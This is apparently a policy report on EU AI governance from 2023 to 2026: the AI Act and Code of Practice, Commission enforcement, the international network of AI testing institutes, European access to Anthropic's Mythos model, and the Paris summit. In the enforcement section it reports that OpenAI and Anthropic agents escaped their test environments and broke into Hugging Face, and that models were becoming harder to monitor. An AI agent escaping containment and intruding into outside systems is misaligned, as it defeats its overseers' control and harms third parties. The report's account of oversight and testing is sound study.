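Negotiators reached a compromise on the night of 8 December 2023. It made the duties binding but applied the heavier ones only to models with systemic risk, and it let providers use a code of practice to show compliance. France, Germany and Italy lost on the main principle but gained a narrower scope and a role for industry in the details. Macron complained a few days later that Europe risked regulating things it would no longer produce. He hosted the Paris summit 14 months later, while the Commission was preparing to apply the rules.

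### Turning the Seoul promises into a Code of Practice

The Act does not specify in detail how to test a model or when a risk is too high. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting of a Code of Practice to provide this detail, with contributions from more than 1,000 companies, researchers and civil society groups. Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical measures against systemic risk while also leading the scientific report that governments had welcomed at Bletchley Park. The drafters missed their May 2025 deadline and submitted the Code on 10 July.

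The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk (Arab48, *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي*, 2026). This chapter has much in common with the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul, but it involves a regulator, while the Seoul text relied on companies alone.

| | Seoul commitments, 2024 | Safety chapter of the Code, 2025 |
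|---|---|---|
| Plan for severe risks | The company publishes a framework | The company also gives the full framework to the AI Office |
| Limit on acceptable risk | The company sets thresholds | The company sets them in advance and justifies them to the AI Office |
| Outside testing | The company considers it where appropriate | The company normally has to use independent evaluators |
| Serious incidents | No reporting deadline | First report due within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
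| Risk remains too high | The company does not develop or deploy the model | The company does not go ahead until it has reduced the risk |

The company still sets its own limits under the Code. However, the AI Office can see the reasoning behind them and can question it.

Companies can choose whether to sign the Code, but they must meet their obligations under the AI Act either way. Those that do not sign must show that they comply by "alternative adequate means", according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission must also take commitments under the Code into account when it decides on a fine, which gives companies another reason to sign.

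OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral AI signed the Code. Meta refused in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. xAI signed only the safety chapter and criticised other parts, especially those on copyright. All seven companies had joined the Seoul commitments. Meta's refusal suggests it found similar promises less attractive once a regulator with the power to fine would review them. xAI's choice suggests copyright could cause more disagreement between companies and Brussels than severe risks did.

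### What the law gives European negotiators

The Commission set up the AI Office in January 2024, before the AI Act was in force, to prepare for enforcement. The office's tasks included working with similar institutions abroad and supporting international agreements on AI. In July 2024 it held a technical dialogue with the American AI Safety Institute on subjects such as marking AI-generated content. The Act gave the Commission a permanent office with technical staff and a reason to understand frontier models in detail, though the Commission could have talked to American officials without the law.

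The Act also gives the EU leverage over companies that want access to its market. The British institute needed companies' permission to examine their models, whereas the Commission can demand access and fine a company that refuses. The AI Office sent its first questions to leading developers in August 2026. *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*, in Diário de Notícias, reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon that all of them had answered. Arab48 reported that Chinese companies also received requests. This leverage applies to companies rather than governments, and a company may choose not to offer a product in the EU. Meta, for example, withheld a version of its Llama model from the EU in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation.

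A third advantage is that the Act is a complete legal text that other governments can copy. South Korea adopted a general AI law in December 2024 with several similar features, including duties for "high-impact" uses and a requirement for large foreign companies to appoint a local representative. European negotiators can point to such laws as evidence that the Act works outside Europe, although similar rules can have other origins.

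### Where the law limits what Europe can say or share

The AI Office will learn of test results, security weaknesses and other information that foreign institutes would like to have, but it cannot share this information freely. Everyone who applies the Act must protect trade secrets and public and national security interests, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*. Article 78 allows the Commission and member states to exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under a confidentiality agreement that offers adequate protection. A British or Japanese official who asks about a dangerous result may therefore have to wait for such an agreement.

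The Commission also did not publicly name the companies that received its August requests, and in September it declined to say which versions of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were available in the EU. Oxford Law Blogs (2025) criticised the Act for failing to distinguish between publishing information and disclosing it confidentially to a regulator. Publication can help competitors copy a model, but disclosure to a regulator under strict secrecy rules is much less risky. The same distinction matters for safety institutes, which could share results with each other without publishing them.

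The Act's national security exclusion also covers military and defence uses, whether a public body or a private company carries them out, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*. The drafters considered public international law a better framework for military AI, so governments discuss it in other forums. The Netherlands hosted the first summit on responsible military AI in The Hague in February 2023 and co-hosted the second with South Korea in 2024. The Act gives the Commission no regulatory role in the military uses discussed at such meetings.

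The AI Act's exclusion for military and national security systems covers only those used exclusively for these purposes, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS notes in *General about the AI Act*, so a company cannot exempt a chatbot by also selling it to an army. But the AI Office would have no power to inspect a model developed solely for an intelligence service, even though it could be just as dangerous as a commercial one.

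The US government has also opposed the law. Vice President JD Vance attacked excessive regulation at the Paris summit in February 2025. Two months later, the American mission to the EU sent the Commission and several European governments a letter objecting to the draft Code of Practice, according to Bloomberg. The experts drafting the Code finished it anyway. In September 2026, Virkkunen argued that the United States was reaching the same protections through its courts and state laws (Stan, 2026, *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*).

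American pressure may still affect what the EU does next. In *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, Risto Uuk (2026) of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, cited a New York Times report that von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to regulate more strictly. They were weighing the economic and geopolitical drawbacks of acting if other countries did not follow.

### Does the AI Act have a Brussels effect?

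The European Commission presents the Act as a source of influence that "positions Europe to play a leading role globally" (*AI Act*). Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this kind of influence the "Brussels effect" in 2012. She described how companies may follow EU rules everywhere because separate products would cost more, and how foreign governments may adopt similar laws, sometimes because those companies ask for them.

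Bradford's theory requires the EU to have a large market, the capacity to regulate and strict rules. Companies must be unable to escape those rules by moving elsewhere, and it must be impractical for them to sell one version of a product in Europe and another abroad.

Frontier models only partly meet the last condition. A developer normally trains a large model once and can use the same safety tests for every market, so European testing duties may improve the model that Americans and Indians use. But the developer can still launch the model later in the EU or switch off a feature there. Companies are therefore more likely to apply EU rules on training and testing worldwide than rules on labels or local services.

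Laws elsewhere give a mixed picture:

| Place | What lawmakers did | Similarity to the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Passed a general AI law in December 2024 | Fairly close, but with much lower fines |
| Brazil | The Senate passed a bill in December 2024 | Close, with stricter duties for riskier uses |
| California | Passed a frontier AI law in September 2025 | Partial: safety frameworks and incident reports, but no general rules for AI products |
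| Japan | Passed an AI promotion law in May 2025 | Slight, with no fines |
| Canada | A bill on "high-impact" systems lapsed in January 2025 | Some shared ideas, but it never became law |

A law can resemble the AI Act without being copied from it. California requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, an idea that companies had already accepted in Seoul. Its law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. US President Joe Biden used the same number in an executive order in October 2023, before the EU had agreed on its own, so California's threshold more probably follows the US order than the AI Act.

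In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung tried to predict the effect by applying conditions like Bradford's to the draft Act and comparing it with earlier EU rules, including those on data protection. They expected both forms of influence for at least parts of the Act, especially where large American technology companies offered high-risk systems. Alex Engler of Brookings was more doubtful the same year, expecting strong effects on AI inside internationally traded products but weaker ones on software that companies adapt to local conditions, such as hiring tools.

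Evidence from privacy law is firmer because researchers could observe the law's effects. Christian Peukert and colleagues, in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (2022), followed more than 110,000 websites for 18 months around the start of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation in May 2018. Websites reduced their connections to outside technology companies. Some did so even though the regulation did not bind them, which is the kind of spillover Bradford described. The study also found that Google lost less ground than its smaller competitors, so a rule can spread and also strengthen a dominant company.

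Thousands of small website owners may prefer one cautious solution, while the few developers of frontier models can afford lawyers and separate versions for each region. The two AI studies were forecasts about a draft that lacked today's rules for general-purpose models. The evidence so far suggests that the Act has influenced some foreign laws and gives global developers a reason to prepare common safety documents, but it has not become the world's standard.

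European politicians still disagree about the effects of strict AI rules. In a European Parliament debate in October 2026, the Polish member Arkadiusz Mularczyk suggested that such rules could discourage investment while Europe was behind the United States and China. Christian Vigenin, a Bulgarian Socialist, answered that others would start to follow Europe's example, according to Fakti.bg's *Christian Vigenin*.

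### What the 2026 omnibus delayed

Foreign governments considering a similar law then saw the EU postpone part of its own. In July 2026 the EU adopted an omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act. It delayed the main rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in recruitment, by 16 months, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. It also delayed the rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices and lifts, by a year, to 2 August 2028.

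The reasons were mostly work the EU had not finished. According to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late technical standards and unprepared national authorities made compliance more burdensome than expected. This was awkward for diplomats promoting the Act as a model, because a country with fewer regulators than the EU could reasonably wonder how it would implement a similar law.

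The delay did not affect the model rules most relevant to frontier AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) reported that providers have had duties under these rules since 2 August 2025 and that the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Lawmakers also made the Act stricter by banning AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. The ban began to apply on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026).

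The omnibus is therefore not a general retreat, though it can easily look like one from abroad. In Uuk's summary, the New York Times described the Act in September 2026 as a former blueprint that had become a "cautionary tale". The newspaper cited the delays and a lack of staff and money.

### The first use of enforcement powers

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to put increasing pressure on a model provider:

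1. It can request documents and information.
2. If the answers are insufficient, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it.
3. It can require the provider to comply with the Act or reduce a risk, and it can restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

Fines are possible for breaking the rules or for failing to cooperate at any of these stages.

The AI Office sent its first requests for information within a month. Andreas Mätzler dates them to 24 August (*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*), while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August, a Saturday. Mätzler's date seems more likely because his firm represents model providers in the EU and dealt with them directly.

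One set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, independent evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published detailed summaries of their training data and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. The letters were titled "Simple request for information", but a model provider that ignores such a request or gives misleading answers can be fined under Article 101.

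The requests followed an incident in July 2026, when several hundred OpenAI agents, AI programs that carry out tasks on their own, escaped their restricted environment during a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic reported similar escapes. On 11 September, the Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to "get their house in order" and said the Commission could recall models in extreme cases. According to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026), the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before.

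Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported that it is uncertain whether the Act covers such an escape. The Act excludes models in research, development or prototyping before they reach the market, according to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*. On a strict reading, a developer could cause damage while testing an unreleased model without breaching the chapter on general-purpose models.

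A Commission official offered a broader reading in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. The official said the Commission would not apply the rules to the testing phase, but they would apply once a model left the test environment and affected the EU market, as had happened with Hugging Face. This reading fits the Act's purpose, because an escaped model can harm people even if it has not been released. It is harder to reconcile with an exclusion that depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market. A company facing a large fine would have good reason to challenge this reading in court.

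According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been, which had affected Europe and how the companies had changed their practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming technically harder to monitor.

Virkkunen said OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents as the Act requires, but the Commission still had no overall picture. She admitted in ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. Even a strict legal duty to report incidents cannot work well under those conditions.

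### Can the EU enforce its own rules?

Some press reports described the Commission's questions as an investigation, but in Lisbon Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first. She added that the Commission could also open investigations, as several US states had already done. This comparison helped the European case because it showed that American authorities were examining the same companies.

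The AI Office's limited capacity is a more serious problem for its standing abroad. Its AI safety unit had only about 40 people in September 2026, according to the New York Times report that Uuk summarised. They supervise some of the world's richest companies, which pay very highly for the same skills the unit needs. The Commission does have outside help from a scientific panel of 60 experts, including Bengio, and has appointed a lead scientific adviser for model testing.

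Criticism has also come from von der Leyen's political allies. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from her party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he wanted and that the Commission's methods did not suit such rapid change. Unlike Washington, which had objected to too much regulation, Voss complained that Brussels was doing too little.

In an open letter to EU leaders in November 2026, civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament identified a weakness in the AI Act, whose strictest duties still depend on what companies report about themselves, including how much compute they used and how their models performed in tests. The signatories wanted the EU to build the capacity to check these claims and to use its full powers, up to fines and removal from the market.

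## The network of safety institutes and Europe's testing bodies, 2024 to 2026

Governments need people who can test a model to check its developer's claims about it. The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes in November 2023, and several other governments set up their own over the next year. Most of these institutes cannot regulate companies. They evaluate models, do research and advise the officials who write the rules (Torchio, *The Paris Summit*, 2025). The EU gave this job to the AI Office, which also enforces the AI Act, so developers have to decide how much to show a testing body that can fine them.

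### How a safety institute tests a model

A useful test starts with the decision it should inform. A ministry deciding whether to warn hospitals about a new model's hacking skills needs different tests from one deciding whether to buy the model. INESIA, the French national institute for AI evaluation and security, advises testers with little time or computing power to start with that decision, according to the British AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). INESIA also suggests beginning with light tests and going deeper only where they show signs of a problem.

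In July 2026 the international network of institutes completed its first guidance document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It covers four tasks:

1. Testers define what they want to measure and choose suitable exercises. For cyberattacks, the model might have to break into a practice computer system.
2. They fix the model's settings and the scoring rules so that others can compare the results.
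3. They try to get the best performance the model can give, for example with better instructions or tools. Specialists call this capability elicitation.
4. They run the tests, keep logs and look for errors, such as a broken tool that made the model fail.

Small choices can change a result completely. Suppose a model succeeds at a hacking exercise in 20% of attempts. If testers allow ten independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

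1 − 0.8^10 ≈ 0.89

One institute could therefore report 20% and another 89% for the same model. The higher figure matters more for an attacker who can keep trying, and the lower one for a company that needs the model to work the first time.

Institutes also ask experts to get around a model's safeguards. For some risks, they compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. A success shows the model can do something dangerous, but a failure is weaker evidence that it can't, because a more skilled tester might have succeeded. Since the model might also have refused a task it could do, testers often want a version without the usual safeguards, which normally only the developer can provide.

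### How the Network began

Governments had said in the annex to the Seoul Declaration that they aimed to connect their institutes. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes held its first meeting in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. Its founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United States was the first chair, according to ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024).

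Three of the ten members were European. France has its own seat in addition to the EU's, while the other 26 member states take part only through the EU. Germany and Italy could have joined because they had signed the Seoul annex, but the American government announced in September 2024 that Kenya would be the last member for the time being, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Norway and Switzerland are not members either.

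The mission statement describes the Network as a forum for technical experts. Members plan to work together on research, testing and guidance, and to help countries with less expertise take part. They may share results from domestic tests "as appropriate", so no member has to reveal what it knows about a particular model.

The first meeting had three tracks, set out in the European Commission's *Fostering global AI safety* (2024):

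- **Synthetic content.** Members discussed how to label AI-generated material and prevent harmful output, such as images of child sexual abuse.
- **Testing of foundation models.** They looked at a prototype of a joint test, with the long-term aim of dividing up testing work between institutes.
- **Risk assessment.** They prepared to endorse a joint technical statement on how to assess the risks of advanced AI.

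The AI Office and the United Kingdom coordinated the risk statement. Under the statement, assessments should be transparent, comprehensive, reproducible and useful for decisions, involve a range of stakeholders, and be repeated as models change. The EU had a leading role in this track even though its rules for general-purpose models would not apply for another nine months. Funders also promised more than $11 million for research on AI-generated content (Jackson, 2024, *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety*).

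### What the joint tests found

The Network ran three joint exercises in its first year. They were mainly trials of the testing methods.

| Exercise | Models | What members tested | European participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Meta's Llama 3.1 405B | Academic knowledge, invented facts and performance in several languages | United Kingdom, as one of three leaders |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 27B | Safeguards in ten languages | EU, France, United Kingdom |
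| July 2025 | A mix of open and closed models | AI agents: data leaks, fraud and cyberattacks | EU, France, United Kingdom |

The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore led the first exercise. One task tested whether the model invented details when answering questions about a supplied text. The testers found that small differences in method could noticeably change the scores, so two institutes could disagree about a model only because they had set up the test differently.

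Singapore led the second exercise. The participants used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in Cantonese, English, Farsi, French, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. They covered privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards ("jailbreaks"). The safeguards varied in strength by language and type of harm. The testers used another AI model to score many of the answers, and its scores did not always match those of human reviewers.

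French was the only EU language in this exercise apart from English, so it provided no direct evidence about how the models behaved in German, Polish or Italian. Its figures also need care. If the organisers spread 6,000 prompts evenly, each combination of language and harm had about 120:

6,000 ÷ (10 × 5) = 120

If a model answered 90% of those 120 prompts safely, the usual 95% margin of error would be about 5 percentage points either way:

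1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 120) ≈ 0.054

A gap of two or three points between two languages could therefore be due to chance. A poor translation could also create a gap unrelated to the model, and the participants recommended translations that took account of local culture.

Singapore led the agent exercise's work on data leaks and fraud, and the United Kingdom led its work on cyberattacks. An agent carries out a task in many steps, so testers have to check what it did along the way as well as the final result. The participants explicitly prioritized testing methods over the models' scores, so the exercise cannot show that one model was safer than another.

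The United States helped lead the first of the three exercises but was not among the named participants in the other two. The exercises gave the AI Office and INESIA practice in working with other institutes. None was a joint inspection of an unreleased frontier model, and they did not settle whether developers would let those bodies test the models that worried governments most.

### Why the Network dropped "safety" from its name

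In early December 2025 the members met in San Diego, alongside a large AI research conference. On 9 December the British government announced a new name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The United Kingdom became the Network's coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the change to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The new name dropped the word ‘safety’, which the trade press noticed immediately, as in MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025).

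Two leading members had already made similar changes. In February 2025 the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute, with more emphasis on crime and national security. In June 2025 the US government renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The US administration disliked talk of AI safety, which it associated with excessive regulation. A name about measurement was easier for Washington to accept and also suited the EU, which needs reliable tests for its own law. The British announcement did not give politics as a reason, but American preferences very probably played a part.

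The Network's work also shows American influence. NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, said in its account of the San Diego meeting that the members' preliminary consensus reflected many of CAISI's efforts. The Network's first guidance document complements a NIST publication on the same subject. The Network's guidance is mainly for outside evaluators, who test models for companies or governments, and does not cover how much risk governments should accept.

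That is narrower than the programme in San Francisco, where members also discussed harmful synthetic content and wrote a statement on risk. UK AISI described the change as a refocusing on the science behind evaluation. The members can agree more easily on how to measure a risk than on what a government should do about it, particularly when one of them is a regulator. They are still concerned with dangerous capabilities, and in Seoul in July 2026 they agreed to pay particular attention to AI agents in their next guidance. The Canadian institute argued that evaluators should publish as much as possible about their methods but withhold details that could help someone build a weapon or attack a computer system.

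### Europe's testing bodies compared

European testing bodies differ greatly in size and legal power. The table gives the latest figures, with their dates.

| Body | Legal status | Staff and money | Power over developers | Access to Claude Mythos in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Part of the European Commission | More than 125 staff in 2025; about 40 in the AI safety unit in September 2026 | Can demand information and access, and the Commission can issue fines | None confirmed |
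| UK AI Security Institute | Part of a British government department | About £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff in 2025 | None; it tests by agreement | Tested the preview version |
| INESIA (France) | Partnership of existing public bodies | Uses its members' staff | None of its own | None confirmed |
| AISI Deutschland (Germany) | Based inside two federal agencies; formally announced in August 2026 | No firm long-term plans by late October 2026 | None of its own | Its cybersecurity partner had not tested Mythos by late October 2026 |

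The AI Office's staff total is hard to compare with the British figure because many of its staff work on research policy, innovation or legal questions. Its safety unit of about 40 people is a better comparison, and is less than half the size of the British technical team. In 2025 the AI Office also offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help with assessing severe risks.

France announced INESIA in early 2025, shortly before the Paris summit. The defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's enterprise department steer it, according to LeMagIT's *Évaluation des risques de l’IA* (2026). Its members are the national cybersecurity agency, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement laboratory and a government unit that analyses digital platforms. They have eleven projects for 2026 and 2027, including tests of AI agents and evaluation tools for at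 least 16 French authorities that apply the AI Act.

INESIA also wants to provide a counterweight to developers' own risk analyses. For the most serious dangers, such as offensive hacking and biological weapons, outsiders generally have to rely on what developers say about their models. Inria has since started a €13.5 million research programme to evaluate the safety and reliability of AI systems (LaLIST, *Lancement du programme Évaluation de l’IA*, 2026). That sum is the programme's funding and does not indicate the size of INESIA's budget.

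**Germany** signed the Seoul annex in May 2024, but its National Security Council did not decide to create an institute until 8 June 2026. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger wanted world-class experts who could quickly test models such as Mythos, according to dpa-AFX's *Bundesregierung gründet KI-Sicherheitsinstitut*. The industry group Bitkom wanted Germany to follow the British model as closely as possible and to pay salaries above the normal public scale, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenights an AI Safety Institute*.

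The government formally announced AISI Deutschland on 31 August 2026. *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026) notes that a ministry spokesperson had reportedly confirmed early that month that the institute's core was already operating. The institute began without a separate organisation. According to dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start*, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) handles attacks and misuse, while the Federal Network Agency handles unintended errors, such as a medical AI missing a tumour. The article points out that some cases don't fit neatly into either category. For example, an AI agent that breaks into a real company during a test is both a security breach and an unintended error.

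In late October the German government still had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or funding, according to the Deutscher Bundestag's *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026). Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of making the institute a limited company owned by the federal government. They expect it to join the international group, but Germany was not among the group's ten members in July 2026.

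Spain and Italy have chosen authorities whose main task is supervision. Spain created a dedicated AI supervisory agency, AESIA, which began work in A Coruña in 2024. An Italian law of 2025 gave the main AI tasks to the existing digital and cybersecurity agencies. These bodies may examine AI products, but neither country is a member of the Network.

### Can a regulator also be a research partner?

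Most members of the Network need developers' goodwill. A developer might show a research institute an early model with a serious flaw to get help fixing it. It could reasonably be more careful with the AI Office, which might later use the same flaw as evidence in a case against it. Its in-house lawyers would probably advise it to answer only what the Office asked.

German interest groups used this argument when they asked for a clear separation between the new institute and the country's regulators. They thought developers would cooperate more readily with a body that could not punish them. Pralle and colleagues report that the BSI has confirmed the institute will not regulate or supervise the market. But both of the institute's founding agencies are regulators, so a cautious developer could still worry about who will see its information.

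France has a milder version of this difficulty, because INESIA cannot fine anyone but helps authorities that can. Separating testers from enforcers helps only if developers also trust the rules on what testers may pass on.

The opposing argument is that, under voluntary access, the developer decides which version to show, for how long and under what conditions, and can refuse when a launch is close or when earlier results have embarrassed it. A legal right to information and access applies to all developers, whether or not they are willing to cooperate.

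Events in 2026 gave this argument some support. OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about their agents' break-ins, and the AI Office sent both companies formal questions after finding the documents insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews report. A research institute could only have asked the companies to volunteer more information.

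The UK institute does its most valuable work before release, when a developer can still change or delay the model. It is doubtful that the Commission could evaluate a model at that stage, at least if the developer has not yet placed it on the EU market, because the AI Act excludes models still in research or development. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, wrote that the Commission could evaluate models before release. The Commission might have strong rights over a released model but still need the company's consent to see the next one.

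The conflict matters mainly when an institute wants to discuss a dangerous result for a particular model, because the AI Office must protect the information it receives as a regulator. The Network's shared guidance is less affected, since the AI Office could write about good risk assessment with the United Kingdom without asking any company for secrets.

### Who was allowed to test Claude Mythos?

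In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, a model exceptionally good at finding security flaws in software. The company gave it only to selected organisations, under Project Glasswing, so that they could repair flaws before criminals found them. The UK institute tested the model during this restricted phase. As of May, it was the only European authority known to have done so, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

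EU bodies waited about five months after the preview for access to a Mythos model:

- **11 May.** Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that OpenAI had offered access to its new cybersecurity model, GPT-5.5-Cyber. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, but they had not reached the stage of discussing access.
- **Late May.** After lobbying by the EU, Anthropic proposed giving Mythos to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency in Greece.
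- **1 June.** Regnier welcomed progress on "potential future access", as quoted in CNA's *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access*.
- **June.** Anthropic released a newer version, Mythos 5, to a limited number of approved partners. ENISA still had no access.
- **10 September.** Regnier confirmed that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it.

Some early headlines were misleading. Mint's *Anthropic grants EU access to Mythos* said in June that the EU was getting the model, although the Commission had spoken only of possible access. Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026) measured a three-month delay, starting when selected partners received Mythos 5. The gap between the British and EU tests was longer because the British institute had already worked on the preview.

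EU access was also narrower. ENISA specialises in cybersecurity, so its tests would not normally cover biological weapons or a model's attempts to escape human control. ENISA did not get the latest version, Mythos 5.1, as Regnier acknowledged in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). The Commission has not said that the AI Office received Mythos.

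The AI Office's power to propose fines does not fully explain the difference, because at least one leading developer was willing to share models with the EU even though the Commission would soon be able to fine it. OpenAI's offer in May explicitly included the AI Office, according to 段's Chinese-language news report *新AI模型太強惹議！歐盟要求先審 OpenAI率先表態 Anthropic仍未鬆口*. George Osborne, who leads OpenAI's work with governments, said that AI companies should not be the only judges of cybersecurity. By September ENISA had received several OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to Regnier in The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

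ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was the obvious recipient of a hacking model, though Anthropic's choice could also suggest that it preferred a body outside the AI Office. There is better evidence that the American government was an obstacle to European access. Anthropic reportedly told the Commission that it needed permission from Washington, and EU officials raised this with the US administration. The White House then restricted foreign access to Mythos and to Fable, another Anthropic model, before easing the limits. Anthropic declined to comment when the Commission announced ENISA's access.

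The British experience also weakens the case for relying on goodwill. The UK institute cannot fine anyone, and good relations had helped it test Mythos early. But it did not receive Mythos 5.1, according to a person familiar with the matter whom Business Standard paraphrased.

It is less clear that ENISA got access to Mythos because of EU law. The Commission's enforcement powers over general-purpose models took effect on 2 August, and ENISA got access within six weeks. But talks had been under way for months, the White House had eased its restrictions, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement" rather than a legal demand. Nobody has reported that the Commission used its power to compel access.

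Scientific skill may be a more practical source of influence. Bruno Sportisse, the head of Inria, argued in Alliancy's *L’Inria doit faire de la recherche de très haut niveau dans l’urgence* that developers will want to talk to public researchers who have good tests of their own. The British institute had the most experienced team in Europe and got early access to Mythos, which fits that view. But Sportisse stressed that outsiders cannot evaluate a model properly unless developers share technical information, such as its internal parameters. Germany's BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested it by late October, according to mobiFlip's *Bundesregierung*.

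## The Paris and New Delhi summits, 2025 to 2026

The safety institutes grew out of the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits, where governments mainly discussed the risks of AI. France and India, which hosted the next two summits, gave more time to investment, jobs and access to the technology. In Paris, the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign a statement that every EU member state signed. Both countries signed the New Delhi summit's statement a year later.

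### What France and India put on the agenda

France held the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, with India as co-chair. Participants came from more than 100 countries and included ministers, company heads, researchers and campaigners. The final statement had five themes, according to Down To Earth's *AI Summit 2025* (2025): global governance, trust, jobs, AI for the public good, and innovation and culture. Safety, which had been the main subject at Bletchley Park, came under trust.

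A working group of 29 states, six international organisations, seven technology companies and ten civil society groups spent seven months preparing the governance theme. Abhishek Singh of India's information technology ministry and Henri Verdier of the French foreign ministry chaired the group. Their *Statement on International Artificial Intelligence Governance* described governance as a broad subject, ranging from technical standards and ethics guidelines to safety frameworks.

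On the second day, the French presidency published the outcome as the *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025). The signatories wanted to make AI accessible to more countries, avoid market concentration and limit its environmental impact. They also noted that this was the first summit in the series to discuss AI's energy use.

The statement has one paragraph on safety, which is three sentences long. The signatories praised the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and "noted" the voluntary commitments made there. They promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity" and to continue their work on transparency. The statement does not contain the words "frontier" or "catastrophic", and it does not mention biological weapons or cyberattacks.

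The practical projects mostly aimed to benefit the public. Nine countries, four of them EU members (Finland, France, Germany and Slovenia), founded a platform for public interest AI. Current AI, a partnership that includes France, Germany, Google and Salesforce, started with $400 million for projects such as high-quality public data and open-source tools. It aimed to raise up to $2.5 billion over five years, according to Gulf Times' *France, EU promise to cut red tape on tech at AI summit*. Ninety-one partners, including 37 technology companies and ten countries, formed a coalition for environmentally sustainable AI, announced in the French Ministry for Ecological Transition's *New Coalition aims to put Artificial Intelligence on a more sustainable path* (2025).

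### The EU delegation and the €200 billion

According to the Élysée (2025), the EU helped to organise the summit through its Digital Europe Programme, which funds digital projects. Von der Leyen brought two of the Commission's executive vice-presidents, Virkkunen and Stéphane Séjourné, who is responsible for prosperity and industrial strategy.

The AI Office coordinated a panel on trustworthy AI, where Virkkunen reported on the draft Code of Practice, and a workshop on European AI companies and "AI factories", which give start-ups and researchers access to public supercomputers. The office therefore also helped to promote the development of advanced models, which it was about to supervise. The European Commission noted that some countries outside the EU are partners in the factories, including Norway in the Finnish one and Türkiye in the Spanish one.

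In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) called Paris "the third Summit on AI safety", although the hosts had dropped "safety" from the summit's title. She said some people expected models to approach human reasoning within a year, but she spent most of the speech on Europe's place in the global race for AI. She did not mention the testing and alert systems she had proposed at Bletchley Park.

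Her main announcement was InvestAI, which aimed to mobilise €200 billion:

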